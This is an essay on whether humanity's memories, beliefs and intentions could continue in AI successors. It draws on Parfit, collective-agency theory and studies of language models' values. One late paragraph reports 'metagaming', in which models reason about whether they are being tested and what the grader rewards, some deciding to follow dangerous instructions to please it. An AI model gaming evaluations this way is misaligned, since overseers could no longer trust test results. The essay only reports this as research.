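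Margaret Gilbert argues that the summative account misdescribes what people ordinarily mean. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), she proposes that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it. Suppose the members of a parish council let "the old bridge is unsafe" stand as the council's view, though several of them privately think the bridge will last another fifty years. If one of them tells a reporter that the bridge is fine, the others may feel entitled to rebuke her. Gilbert's explanation is that the members have a joint commitment to believe the proposition "as a body", which obliges them to watch what they say. She develops this explanation in *Remarks on collective belief* (1994).

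Some philosophers object that this is not belief. The council might adopt the view that the bridge is unsafe because it needs a grant for repairs, but a person cannot come to believe that a bridge is unsafe because the belief would bring in money. These philosophers think the council merely accepts the statement as a means to its goals.

Whichever word is right, humanity has made no such commitment. People have never all expressed readiness to hold a view together, and infants could not have done so. When a stranger defends slavery, people rebuke him for being wrong, not for breaking a commitment to the rest of the species. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, the futurist Anders Sandberg (2025) points out that a civilization could not be a collective subject if that required an explicit agreement, since nobody can choose to stay out of a civilization.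 He thinks that an explicit agreement may not be necessary. He may be right, but without one it is hard to say what would bind people to a view they do not hold.

Mohammad Shokri, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, suggests a more recent and less demanding account, in which a group believes something if a sufficient majority think it true in the light of considerations that concern the group, and also think that most of the group agree. In this sense, humanity might believe that a large nuclear war would be a disaster. We would need a survey to find out, and humanity would probably have few such beliefs.

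### The discursive dilemma

A better argument that groups can have minds of their own starts from a voting problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, generalized the problem and called it the discursive dilemma.

Suppose that three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. The judges form these opinions:

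| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. Judge 1 thinks there was no breach and Judge 2 thinks there was no contract, so both conclude that the defendant is not liable. But if the court takes a majority vote on all three questions, it will hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable, which is inconsistent. This happens because only Judge 3 belongs to both the majority that sees a valid contract and the majority that sees a breach.

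The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the conclusion, and the defendant is then not liable. Or it can vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, which makes him liable even though two of the three judges think he is not. A group that votes on the premises can even reach a verdict that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each claim has a majority of two to one, so a group that reasons from the premises will make the sacrifice.

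List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. Their proof covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions and their conjunction. No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction if it accepts any combination of rational individual judgments, gives every member equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same rule. To be rational, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its majority on a particular question.

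This also matters for continuity over time. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If the party just takes another majority vote, it may end up with three policies that cannot all be carried out. If it reasons from its earlier votes, it must either accept those judgments or revise them, much as a person does. A party that does this keeps beliefs and acts on them later, which are connections of the kind Parfit describes.

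The dilemma also shows that copying the private opinions of all three judges would not be enough to give an AI successor the court's opinion, which also depends on the court's procedure. But if AI judges replaced the human ones one at a time, and each followed the court's rules and precedents, the court could keep the same views even if the new judges shared few of their predecessors' private opinions. The collective reading makes good sense for a court.

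Humanity has no procedure for forming joint judgments. The essay *Collective Wisdom* explains that a group agent needs an organizational structure for this, such as a voting rule or a protocol for deliberation. Expert panels and courts have one, but a random crowd of pedestrians does not. Science is the best candidate for a human-wide structure. Sandberg notes that its institutions can weed out the mistakes of biased individuals, so the scientific community can know things reliably even when its members are unreliable. No single researcher could defend everything in a modern physics textbook. But scientific consensus usually forms without any rule that turns individual opinions into a joint judgment, and most of humanity takes no part in it. When an academy issues a joint report, the judgment belongs to the academy rather than to humanity.

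### Shared plans and group agents

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman explains shared intention by starting from one person's plans. He imagines planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial, since he has not yet decided how to get from the airport to her house. But it gives him a reason to look for a plane ticket, rules out going to Paris instead, and tends to stay in place unless he learns something new. Such plans connect a person's activities over time, and they are a large part of what Parfit means by connections of intention.

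Two people share an intention to travel to Boston, on Bratman's account, if five conditions hold:

1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. (This rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.)
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another on the way.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
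5. All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

Two people in this position will tend to coordinate and help each other with the luggage, even if they are going for different reasons. Nothing has to exist beyond their two minds and the relations between them.

Humanity does not meet these conditions. Most people have no intentions about what humanity should do, and if one person gave up hope of stopping climate change, billions of others would not change their plans. But Bratman sets larger groups aside and claims only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, so humanity might have intentions in some other way, as states and companies seem to. A country can fight a war with conscripts who do not care who wins, because its government sets the aim and has the authority to direct them.

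All of us together often produce effects that nobody intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses people who jointly cause severe environmental damage while pursuing their own projects. No individual does enough to intend the damage, and the polluters as a group seem too poorly integrated to intend anything.

Treaties are closer to what the collective reading needs. Sandberg mentions the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In such agreements, governments look at the evidence, adopt a common aim and change what they do. Sandberg still calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable", because the world's institutions have too little control over what humanity does as a whole. Treaties bind the states that sign them, and a state can usually withdraw.

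The eradication of smallpox is probably the strongest example. The member states of the World Health Organization resolved in 1959 to eradicate the disease and declared in 1980 that they had succeeded. Many of the officials who finished the work had not begun it, so the intention did pass from one set of people to another. But the intention belonged to the organization and its member states. A villager who let a stranger vaccinate her child might never have heard of the plan. Humanity benefited from the project and supplied everyone who worked on it, but that does not mean that humanity intended it.

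The same is true of the imaginary five-hundred-year plan to clean up nuclear waste. If the world's governments adopted it and AI successors finished it, the successors would be carrying out an intention of those governments. To attribute that intention to humanity, one would have to show that the governments had authority to decide for everyone, including people who had no say in choosing them.

### Humanity as an adolescent

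The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has done much to popularize the idea of humanity as a single agent. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), he asks readers to take the perspective of humanity as a whole, including the hundred billion people who came before us and all future generations. He compares humanity to an adolescent, quickly gaining strength but still impulsive and careless about risk, because our species is about 200,000 years old and a typical species lasts about a million. In *The Precipice*, published the same year, he describes humanity as a group agent with its own virtues and vices, but leaves open whether these matter morally in themselves or are just useful for diagnosing our weaknesses.

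An obvious objection is that humanity has memories, beliefs and intentions only metaphorically. Ord concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and struggle to act together even when they must. He replies that this is true of all collective agents, and that we still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities.

This reply overlooks that humanity has no way of arriving at a collective view. A company's directors may disagree, but their vote settles what the company will do. The discursive dilemma shows that a group whose members disagree can still have a coherent view, as long as it has some way of arriving at one. The comparison with adolescence is also weak because an adolescent remembers some of his childhood and had a single mind throughout it, whereas for most of the last 200,000 years humanity consisted of scattered groups that did not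 know of each other's existence.

Ord wants people to ask what they could accomplish if they acted together, and that question makes sense even if humanity has never been an agent. But the collective reading requires humanity to be an actual agent, because if its agency were only a useful fiction, humanity would have no beliefs or intentions to pass on.

Sandberg defends a more literal view, at least for character. He considers several accounts of group virtue, including one from the philosophers Ryan and Meghan Byerly on which a group has a virtue to the extent that it is disposed to behave in the way characteristic of that virtue. On such an account, a civilization could be patient without feeling anything, if it made long-range plans and kept short-term impulses in check. But having the right dispositions is a weak requirement. Sandberg gives the example of a market that produces general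 prosperity although no trader is aiming at it. The market would count as virtuous on one purely behavioural account, but not on stricter accounts that require someone in it to be pursuing the good result.

He also considers the old idea that history follows general laws whatever people intend, which would leave humanity with nothing to decide. He answers that small events sometimes change the whole, as when a particular group of people met at Bretton Woods in 1944 and set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This is a fair answer to determinism, but a few delegations, rather than humanity, made the decisions at Bretton Woods.

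Character is the easiest of humanity's supposed states to take literally, and the easiest for successors to continue. The Byerlys argue that a group's virtues do not depend on which individuals belong to it. If a civilization's patience lies in its laws and institutions, AI systems could run those institutions just as patiently. But aliens who had never heard of us might be equally patient, so a shared trait counts as a connection only if the successors have it because we did.

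### The United States as a conscious being

On List and Pettit's approach, a court can have beliefs without feeling anything. But humanity could remember an experience from the inside only if it had experiences of its own, beyond those of individual people.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *If materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious* (2015) that a country might have memories, beliefs and intentions. Materialists think that consciousness depends only on how physical things are organized. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and they would say the same of sufficiently intelligent aliens, whatever those aliens had in place of brains. Schwitzgebel imagines one species whose thinking goes on partly in detachable limbs that communicate by light, and another whose heads contain millions of insects that do the work of neurons. If these creatures talked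 and behaved as intelligently as we do, denying that they were conscious because of their unusual parts would seem like prejudice. The United States also has widely scattered parts that exchange huge amounts of information. It takes in resources, defends itself, monitors its own condition and issues statements about its plans.

One could respond that nothing conscious can have other conscious beings as parts. Schwitzgebel finds this rule unmotivated, since it implies that a creature could lose its consciousness just because something inside it had become conscious, even if its behavior stayed the same. Perhaps a better response is that the exchanges between citizens are not organized in the way consciousness requires. After all, the trees, fungi and insects of a forest also exchange a great deal of information. Nobody knows which kind of organization produces consciousness, so both this response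 and the original argument are hard to evaluate. Some people will conclude that materialism must be false.

Even if the argument works for the United States, it may not extend to humanity. Humanity has more people and just as much communication, but no government, no army and nobody who speaks for it. A conscious humanity would also lack the memories that the collective reading is about. Its experiences would be no more available to us than ours are to our neurons, and we have no reason to think it would remember the Black Death or the moon landings.

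Still, this is the only version of the collective reading on which Parfit's thought experiments would apply directly. If humanity were a conscious subject, and AI systems gradually took over the work of its human parts, its mind might continue much as a person's might if surgeons replaced his neurons one at a time. Even then, it would be odd for the humans to find this reassuring, since unlike neurons they have lives of their own to lose.

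### What remains of the collective reading

Humanity literally has very little of what Relation R requires. It has a few beliefs, in the thin sense that most people share them, and it may have some dispositions that amount to character. It also has an enormous store of knowledge, if having knowledge only requires that somebody can find and use it. Memories of experiences belong to individual people, communicative memory to families and generations, and most cultural memory to nations and religions. The clearest examples of groups with beliefs and intentions are courts, companies, states and international organizations.

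Parfit's framework is hard to apply to humanity because his threshold for strong connectedness depends on what is normal in actual people's lives. There are no other humanities from which to work out what is normal for ours, so nobody can say whether humanity today is strongly connected to humanity a century ago, let alone to future AI systems. Anyone who applies Relation R to humanity as a whole would have to choose a new threshold and explain why meeting it matters.

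The reading is much more plausible for particular institutions. A court, a university or the World Health Organization could keep its records, procedures and plans while AI systems gradually took over from its human members. It might still be the same institution, with many of the same beliefs and intentions. But if a university carried on without any people, its former professors would have little reason to think that humanity had survived.

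Humanity could also become more of an agent than it is now. Sandberg thinks it may be slowly gaining autonomy as global institutions grow, and that AI might help it coordinate well enough to act as an agent. Suppose governments built a common body able to judge and plan for everyone, and AI systems did much of its deliberating. That body could go on following its own decisions after the last human had died. This would be real collective continuity, but it would extend back only to when the body began to deliberate. The body would know about earlier human history from other people's accounts rather than from its own memory.

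## Chains of connection between people and across generations

If humanity has no mind of its own, the memories, beliefs and intentions that link one generation to the next must belong to individual people, as they do on the person-to-person reading. Parfit never proposed this as an account of human history, but in 1971 he imagined two kinds of beings whose minds pass from one individual to another. Comparing them with us helps show how much humans pass on.

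### Beings who divide

Beings of the first kind are like us except that they reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The first of them, A, divides into two, each of these divides into two, and so on, so a diagram of their lives looks like a tree growing upwards from A. After four divisions the tree has sixteen branches at the top, and Parfit labels the last one B+30. Every division is a case of fission, so A's relation to his two immediate successors is as good as survival.

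B+30 can quasi-remember the life of B+14, who can quasi-remember the life of B+6, and so on back through B+2 to A. This chain makes A psychologically continuous with B+30. But quasi-memories fade, new ambitions replace old ones, and characters gradually change, so A and B+30 may no longer be directly linked. Parfit says A is as distant from B+30 as he himself is from his great-great-grandson.

Parfit's comparison with a great-great-grandson, who is also four generations away, holds only for connectedness. Each being between A and B+30 started life with practically the whole mind of the one before, and no such series links anyone's mind to his great-great-grandson's. Parfit's remark shows how little A has in common with B+30, but it does not show that we are as well placed as A to live on in our descendants.

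In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit retells the story with a woman called Eve and the fiftieth person in her tree, Quinquagesima. Quinquagesima would still inherit some things from Eve, such as the knowledge that her people reproduce by dividing, and the ability to speak or swim. But she may have no distinctive connections to Eve, meaning connections that involve the features that set Eve apart from most of her people. Counting only distinctive connections would also exclude much of what human generations hand down, because nearly everyone can speak and knows that fire burns.

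### Beings who fuse and divide

Beings of the second kind fuse in pairs every autumn and divide every spring, so each life lasts half a year. A being formed this autumn comes from two beings who were alive in the summer, and those two come from up to four who were alive the summer before. If partners always came from unrelated lines, after twenty autumns a being would have more than a million predecessors. A population of a million would run out of unrelated partners before then. Parfit calls any earlier individual with whom a later one is psychologically continuous an "ancestral self". He thinks the phrase would be too broad to be of much use for these beings, since it could apply to everyone who lived before a certain date.

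Human culture has a similar shape. A child learns from parents, teachers, friends and books, and each of her teachers learned from many others. These lines of influence cross so often that they soon connect nearly everyone within any region where people travel and trade. The Americas and the rest of the world had largely separate networks for thousands of years before 1492, but these have since merged.

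But much less passes along each connection between people. Two of Parfit's beings can fuse without losing any of their quasi-memories, whereas a pupil picks up a few things from each teacher. Human memories also do not pass from one person to another in this way. Parfit credits Sydney Shoemaker with showing that quasi-memories can give knowledge of the world only if the remembered observations follow fairly continuous paths through space and time. Parfit thinks that if these paths kept joining and separating, assigning the observations to lasting observers would no longer be useful. Each human's observations follow a single, separate path, and people pass on mostly beliefs and habits.

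### Testimony, teaching and imitation

Suppose a woman tells her grandson about a flood she lived through as a girl, and he comes to believe that the water reached the windowsill. Like a reader of Saint-Simon, he has learned a fact about someone else's past without gaining a quasi-memory of it. Parfit suggests that if people knew they could have quasi-memories of other people's experiences, a quasi-memory might come to them in the guarded form "Someone—probably I—did that", and they might have to work out who it was. The grandson doesn't have to, because he learned about the flood as something that happened to his grandmother.

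Perhaps she tells the story so often that, as an adult, he seems to remember the water coming in. In a case from *Reasons and Persons*, a climber is knocked unconscious in a fall, and a companion later tells him what he shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but Parfit denies that he remembers it, because people never remember the last few experiences before such a blow. His apparent memory comes from what the companion told him. So even within one life, being told about an experience is not the same as remembering it.

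The grandson's apparent memory is slightly closer to a quasi-memory than the climber's. The climber's apparent memory comes from the companion's knowledge of the shout, and would be the same if the climber had never heard it. The grandson's does go back to his grandmother's experience, so someone who thinks that any cause will do might count it as a quasi-memory. But most of its detail, such as the colour of the water and the sound of it on the stairs, would come from his own imagination. Unlike Jane with Paul's storm, he would not know from the inside what the experience was like.

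Testimony connects people more plausibly through beliefs, since it seems natural to say that a belief can continue in somebody else. But beliefs can also spread without continuing from one mind to the next. A priest who has lost his faith can teach the catechism to a child who comes to believe it. The priest does not believe what he teaches, so a chain of believers would be broken at him. And when a teacher proves a theorem, a good pupil believes it because of the proof, and would go on believing it if she found out that the teacher had been bluffing.

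Imitation passes on skills and character. An apprentice may pick up a master's way of holding a brush, and his impatience too. Anyone who accepts what Parfit says about the Replica, whose traits are all copies, can't dismiss the apprentice's impatience as a new trait that merely resembles the master's. It is better to accept that imitation creates real connections and to point out that the apprentice has few of them to any one person, since he took his accent and his politics from others.

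### Promises and unfinished projects

Suppose a dying poet asks a friend to publish his last poems, and she promises to do so and does. The poems are published because he intended it, but he had to ask and she had to agree. She acts on her own intention, and might do so even if she thought the poems were bad. Quasi-intention requires no such agreement. Lefty wakes up already intending to continue the patient's career, though he may change his mind.

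A man who resolved last night to go running wakes up with that resolution, although he might seem to take on the plan again when he gets himself out of bed. Parfit describes how certain sleeping pills can break this link. They erase the memory of the last part of an evening, so a person who makes a decision during that time wakes up without it and has to write himself a letter as though to somebody else. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and could not remember writing it. People need wills and architects' drawings for the same reason, since no direct link carries the intentions of the dead to the living.

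When Mozart died in 1791, he left his Requiem unfinished, and his widow had Franz Xaver Süssmayr complete it. Süssmayr had Mozart's drafts, but where they ran out he had to decide for himself how the music should go. The traveller's Replica in Parfit's story is much better placed to finish the traveller's book because, as Parfit says, he has all of the traveller's intentions as well as the drafts. An heir who comes to care about a dead person's project forms a plan that matches the dead person's and exists because of it. On a broad view of causation, this could count as a connection of intention, but it is a single connection, and she has it only because she judged the project worth adopting.

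### Friends as other selves

Some philosophers think that the links between people differ only in degree from those within a life. David Brink takes this view in *First, Second, and Other Selves*, his discussion of Jennifer Whiting's essays on friendship and personal identity in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He treats fission as the extreme case. If Tom's psychology passes in full to both Dick and Harry, Tom does not literally survive, but they preserve his interests. Friends share experiences, talk, and influence and care about one another, and Brink thinks that this can also extend a person's interests, though not her life.

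Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, finds related views in the work of Carol Rovane and Christine Korsgaard, and tries to show that these views affect what it is rational to do. In her example, someone could cheat a much-loved brother to gain some extra household items when their parents die, perhaps decades from now. People tend to doubt that this would be rational, even from a selfish point of view. Dufner offers two explanations. The person who eventually gets the items may have only loose psychological links to the one who planned the theft. The brother has also helped make the plotter who he is, so betraying him is to a significant extent like betraying oneself.

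The second explanation gives little help to anyone who hopes to live on in other people. Parfit's chains run forward in time, so if the brother shaped the plotter's mind, the plotter carries on something of the brother's, but the brother need not carry on anything of the plotter's. Influence can also come from people we don't want to see flourish, as when a boy grows up fearing a bully, who may shape much of his character.

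Whiting reverses the comparison and thinks we should model concern for our own future selves on concern for a friend. She also thinks the best friendships rest on the friend's good character. Brink objects that basing friendship on character makes it hard to explain why we shouldn't replace a virtuous friend with a more virtuous stranger. He suggests that special concern rests on a shared history instead. This seems right about friends, but it makes concern for distant generations harder to explain, because nobody alive today shares experiences or conversations with people who will live in 300 years, however many intermediaries there are.

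### What a death leaves in place

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that his life once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he became a reductionist. He wrote that after his death, no experiences would be connected to his present ones by direct links such as memory or the carrying out of an intention. But people would have some memories about his life, his thoughts might influence theirs, and they might act on his advice. Death seemed less bad to him when he saw it as breaking the more direct links but leaving these weaker ones in place.

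The relations that survive Parfit's death probably do little to explain the comfort he described. People who believe in souls also leave advice and memories behind, and Parfit presumably expected to do so before he changed his mind about what death takes away. The memories that remain are also memories about him, and no one will quasi-remember his life from the inside. He offered the passage as a report of how the arguments affected him, and accepted that they might affect others differently.

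Parfit's Branch-Line Case suggests how much comfort to expect. The dying traveller talks to a Replica who loves the traveller's wife, will care for his children and will finish his book. Parfit, narrating as the traveller, writes that these facts "console me a little". Parfit thinks the traveller should take much more comfort, but his argument depends on the Replica having inherited practically everything. It gives no similar reason for comfort to someone whose legacy is a few pupils and some good advice.

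### Surviving in the onward rush of humankind

Mark Johnston, a critic of Parfit's reductionist arguments, argues in *Surviving Death* (2010) that good people literally live on after death in "the onward rush of humankind", and that a good person acquires a new face every time a baby is born.

According to Luper's *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, Johnston thinks that there are no lasting selves. When we wake, a perspective opens in which a bedroom and a body appear. We mistake a succession of such perspectives for one lasting thing, much as a film audience sees a gangster where there is only a series of still images. There are persons, but no fact of nature settles which future person each of us will be. That depends on whose interests we identify with, somewhat as whether a surface is red depends partly on how people respond to it. Most of us identify with the interests of one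 future human being. An extremely good person gives everyone's interests the same weight as her own, including those of people born after her death, so on this view she will be those people.

Luper points out that this leaves out nearly everyone. People who love their families and help strangers in distress still fall short of complete impartiality, so they die just as the wicked do. Johnston replied that he was trying to show only that the good are not "patsies" and face death better than the self-involved, not that justice and benefit coincide. This more modest claim may well be true, but Luper doubts that it offers much comfort, because the people who outlive us will die too, and someone who cares about them as much as about herself has more to grieve over. Times Higher Education's *Surviving Death* questions whether Johnston can make the case for literal survival, and whether he is right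 to tie goodness to self-effacement.

The comparison with colour is also doubtful. People do not choose how red things look to them, and caring about an object does not change its colour. If concern could determine who we will be, survival would be partly a moral achievement. That is hard to believe, because selfish people also survive from one day to the next.

Even if Johnston is right, his view does not support the person-to-person reading, because it requires no chain of connection between people. On his view, a saintly woman who dies in Poland survives as a baby born in Peru the next day, though the baby inherits none of her memories, beliefs or plans. Johnston writes about humankind, but if identifying with others is enough, it is not obvious why the others must be human or must have learned anything from us. Someone who expected to live on in AI systems for this reason would not need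 to mention that the systems were trained on human writing.

### Strict links or loose ones

Anyone who defends the person-to-person reading must decide how much has to pass between two people to form a link in the chain. In 1971 Parfit's definition of continuity required only overlapping chains of direct relations, though he added that a full account would have to specify how much continuity was needed. By 1984 he required chains of strong connectedness. The difference is crucial for human beings but hardly matters for beings who divide, since each such being begins with a predecessor's whole mind.

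On the strict definition, with the invented threshold of 500 shared items, no human generation has ever been psychologically continuous with the one before. A daughter might owe 300 of her beliefs, habits and plans to her mother, none of them quasi-memories. That number is probably generous if we leave out what everybody knows, but it is too low for the two to be strongly connected. The same is true of her mother and grandmother. Continuity requires every neighbouring pair to be strongly connected, so the three women do not form a chain. Yet most people think it was a very good thing that humanity survived from 1900 to 2000. If they are right, something other than Relation R made it good, and premise 2 of the extended argument is false on this definition.

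The loose definition counts even a single direct connection, so chains of connection link almost everyone. A tourist who teaches a stranger to whistle becomes one of the stranger's ancestral selves. Parfit's rule about direction stops two pupils from being continuous with each other merely because they had the same teacher, but it no longer rules out continuity once they have talked to each other. In 1973 Parfit compared continuity to being related and connectedness to being closely related. On the loose definition, nearly all of us are related, but in a sense that means very little.

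Such links can also survive a catastrophe. When Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, killing or enslaving its people, the Senate had a farming treatise by the Carthaginian writer Mago translated into Latin. Romans who followed Mago's advice held some of his beliefs because he had held them, so they count as continuous with him under the loose definition. But few people would say that this preserved much of what mattered in the survival of Carthage.

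A defender could look for an intermediate standard that doesn't compare pairs of people, such as the share of one generation's distinctive beliefs, skills and projects that someone in the next generation has taken over. By this measure Carthage did very badly and most human generations have done fairly well, as we would expect from a sensible measure. But it measures something close to cultural continuity, and Parfit's arguments about division do not tell us how much it matters that other people take over a culture's beliefs and projects when none of those who held them will wake up as a later person.

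## What AI systems take over from human minds

The third premise of the extended argument is that psychological links can run from humans to AI successors. Nobody can test this on successors that do not exist yet, but we can look at what language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI agents, pick up from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from.

### How a model learns from people

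A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers feed it books, web pages and other text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Learning some geography helps the model predict the word after "The capital of Peru is", and learning how people quarrel helps it predict the next line of an argument. After training, the model works without the text. It can recite some passages word for word, but most of what it has learned is more general.

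In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Companies also write down the character they want a model to have, OpenAI in its "model spec" and Anthropic in the "constitution" for its model Claude. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that both companies treat these documents as provisional. OpenAI writes its spec for models at most three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways.

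Millions of people wrote the training text, but far fewer supply the judgments, and only a handful of employees write the character documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example, Delphi, a model that researchers trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. Some of the material no longer comes from people. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training text, filter it, label preferences and judge other models' answers.

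### Facts without remembered experience

AI systems easily take over facts and records from human minds. A model can give the date of the Lisbon earthquake and summarize what survivors wrote about it. But a historian can do this too without remembering the earthquake, so knowing these facts is not the same as remembering the event.

A model may meet part of Parfit's definition of quasi-memory. A survivor did feel the floor move, and a model's sentences about it depend on what he felt, through what he wrote. (The next section covers whether training is the right kind of cause.) But the model would also have to seem to remember feeling it. Asked to speak as a survivor, a model will write "I felt the floor move", but it will just as readily write the invented recollections of a sailor on Mars. Its fluency in the first person gives us no reason to think that it seems to remember either experience.

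Text also leaves out most of what people remember. Jane, with her copied memory traces, could recall details of the storm in Venice that Paul had never mentioned to anyone, whereas a model can have only the details that someone recorded.

Records can contain a surprising amount about a person's life. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes an experiment by Laokoon, a Berlin artists' group that obtained five years of one person's Google searches without knowing whose they were. The group reconstructed her life from the searches and filmed an actress re-enacting it. When they traced the woman and introduced her to the actress, she found the reconstruction strikingly accurate in many places, even about how she had felt. She ended the meeting when her own memories began to mix with the performance. The actress knew a great deal about the woman's life but had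 no memories of it.

### Whose beliefs models share

Belief is a better candidate, at least if we count as a model's beliefs whatever it relies on when it answers questions and acts. But agreement about facts is weak evidence that a model got its beliefs from us. A model that gives the right boiling point for water agrees with nearly everyone, but so would a machine that had measured it. Models can also check some of what they learned from us, and then they no longer depend on us for it, just as a pupil who understands the proof of a theorem no longer depends on the teacher. Moral judgments are a clearer test because measurement can't settle them. If a model's moral views resemble those of one population in particular, it probably got them from that population.

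Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese companies. One survey has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and purity, and the other asks how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce and euthanasia. Each model took each survey twenty times in every condition, and its answers were compared with those of about 1,000 Chinese and American people on the first survey and about 5,000 on the second. On both surveys, models from both countries answered more like the Americans, even though the Chinese government requires domestic models to embody socialist values. The Chinese models' lean towards American answers was about a tenth smaller on the second survey, with no detectable difference on the first. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese,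 moved its answers only slightly closer to those of the Chinese respondents.

Other studies find a similar tilt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which five GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models ranked descriptions of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' moral judgments change with the language of the question, but only sometimes match the values of its native speakers.

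Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, draw the stronger conclusion that models resemble no human population. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten scales as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models were further from even the closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (0.484 on their measure). This is compatible with the American tilt, since a model can be closer to the United States than to other countries and still be far from all of them.

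Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than any national population, which they take as a sign that models do not reflect human diversity. This is weaker evidence, because a country's answers come from different people, whereas a model's come from asking the same model repeatedly. One person who took a survey thousands of times would probably not vary much either. The models' distance from every country is harder to dismiss, because nearly all of it comes from a difference in average answers.

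Models have taken over many human beliefs, but unevenly. A liberal American would find more of her moral outlook in them than a Chinese villager would find of his. Models could explain the villager's outlook well without carrying on his beliefs, just as a priest who has lost his faith can still teach the catechism.

### Plans and aims

Human writing is full of plans, from architects' proposals to New Year's resolutions. A model learns to predict such text without adopting the plans in it, so training on resolutions to take up running does not give it an intention to run.

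If a novelist's daughter asks a model to finish her father's last book from his notes, the model acts on her request rather than on an intention of her father's. Its position is much like that of Süssmayr, who completed Mozart's Requiem, except that the model does not continue the project after the task ends.

The developers' own intentions come closer to what Parfit had in mind. Suppose a company intends its models to tell users the truth and trains one until it does. Nobody has to ask this model to be truthful, just as nobody had to ask Lefty to continue the patient's career. This could count as a quasi-intention, formed by the developers and carried out by the model. But it concerns how an assistant should behave, and it belongs to a few employees. No model inherits everyone else's plans for their families, farms or careers in this way.

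Training can also produce aims that no person had. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about whether it is in a test and what the test rewards. In some scenarios, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, this reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model may correctly recognize that researchers are testing its alignment but wrongly conclude that they will reward it for following every instruction, even dangerous ones. The model gets this aim of pleasing the grader from the scoring procedure rather than inheriting it from the humans who designed the procedure.

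Developers have not yet settled how such traits arise. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers could test explanations they have mostly debated qualitatively.

### Character

A person of settled character reacts in similar ways on different days. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent than this in some ways and more consistent in others. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times, with the randomness set low. The answers hardly changed in mathematics, but more than half of the questions about which emoji fits a tweet got inconsistent answers. Across many value questions, however, each model's answers clustered around a centre that was hard to move by instruction. This is somewhat like a moody person with a firm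 temperament, although choosing emoji is a weak test of character.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reviews evidence that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, and that researchers can read a model's moral categories from its internal activity. But like people, models endorse general principles that they fail to apply to particular cases, and they adjust their justifications to suit whoever seems to be asking. A more important limit on the resemblance is that models vary less than people do, and that their moral traits fit together less well than theories of human morality would predict.

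Models mostly acquire a general human manner, specifically that of a polite and well-read assistant. Few of these psychological connections are distinctive in Parfit's sense. A model's patience, for instance, may come from human examples but not from any particular person.

### When models learn from models

If AI successors are to carry anything on for long, later systems will have to get it from earlier ones. Researchers have worried that human material would gradually be lost in the process. The best-known evidence is from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on a set of Wikipedia articles. That model then generated an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

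The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by a reported 20 to 28 points. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

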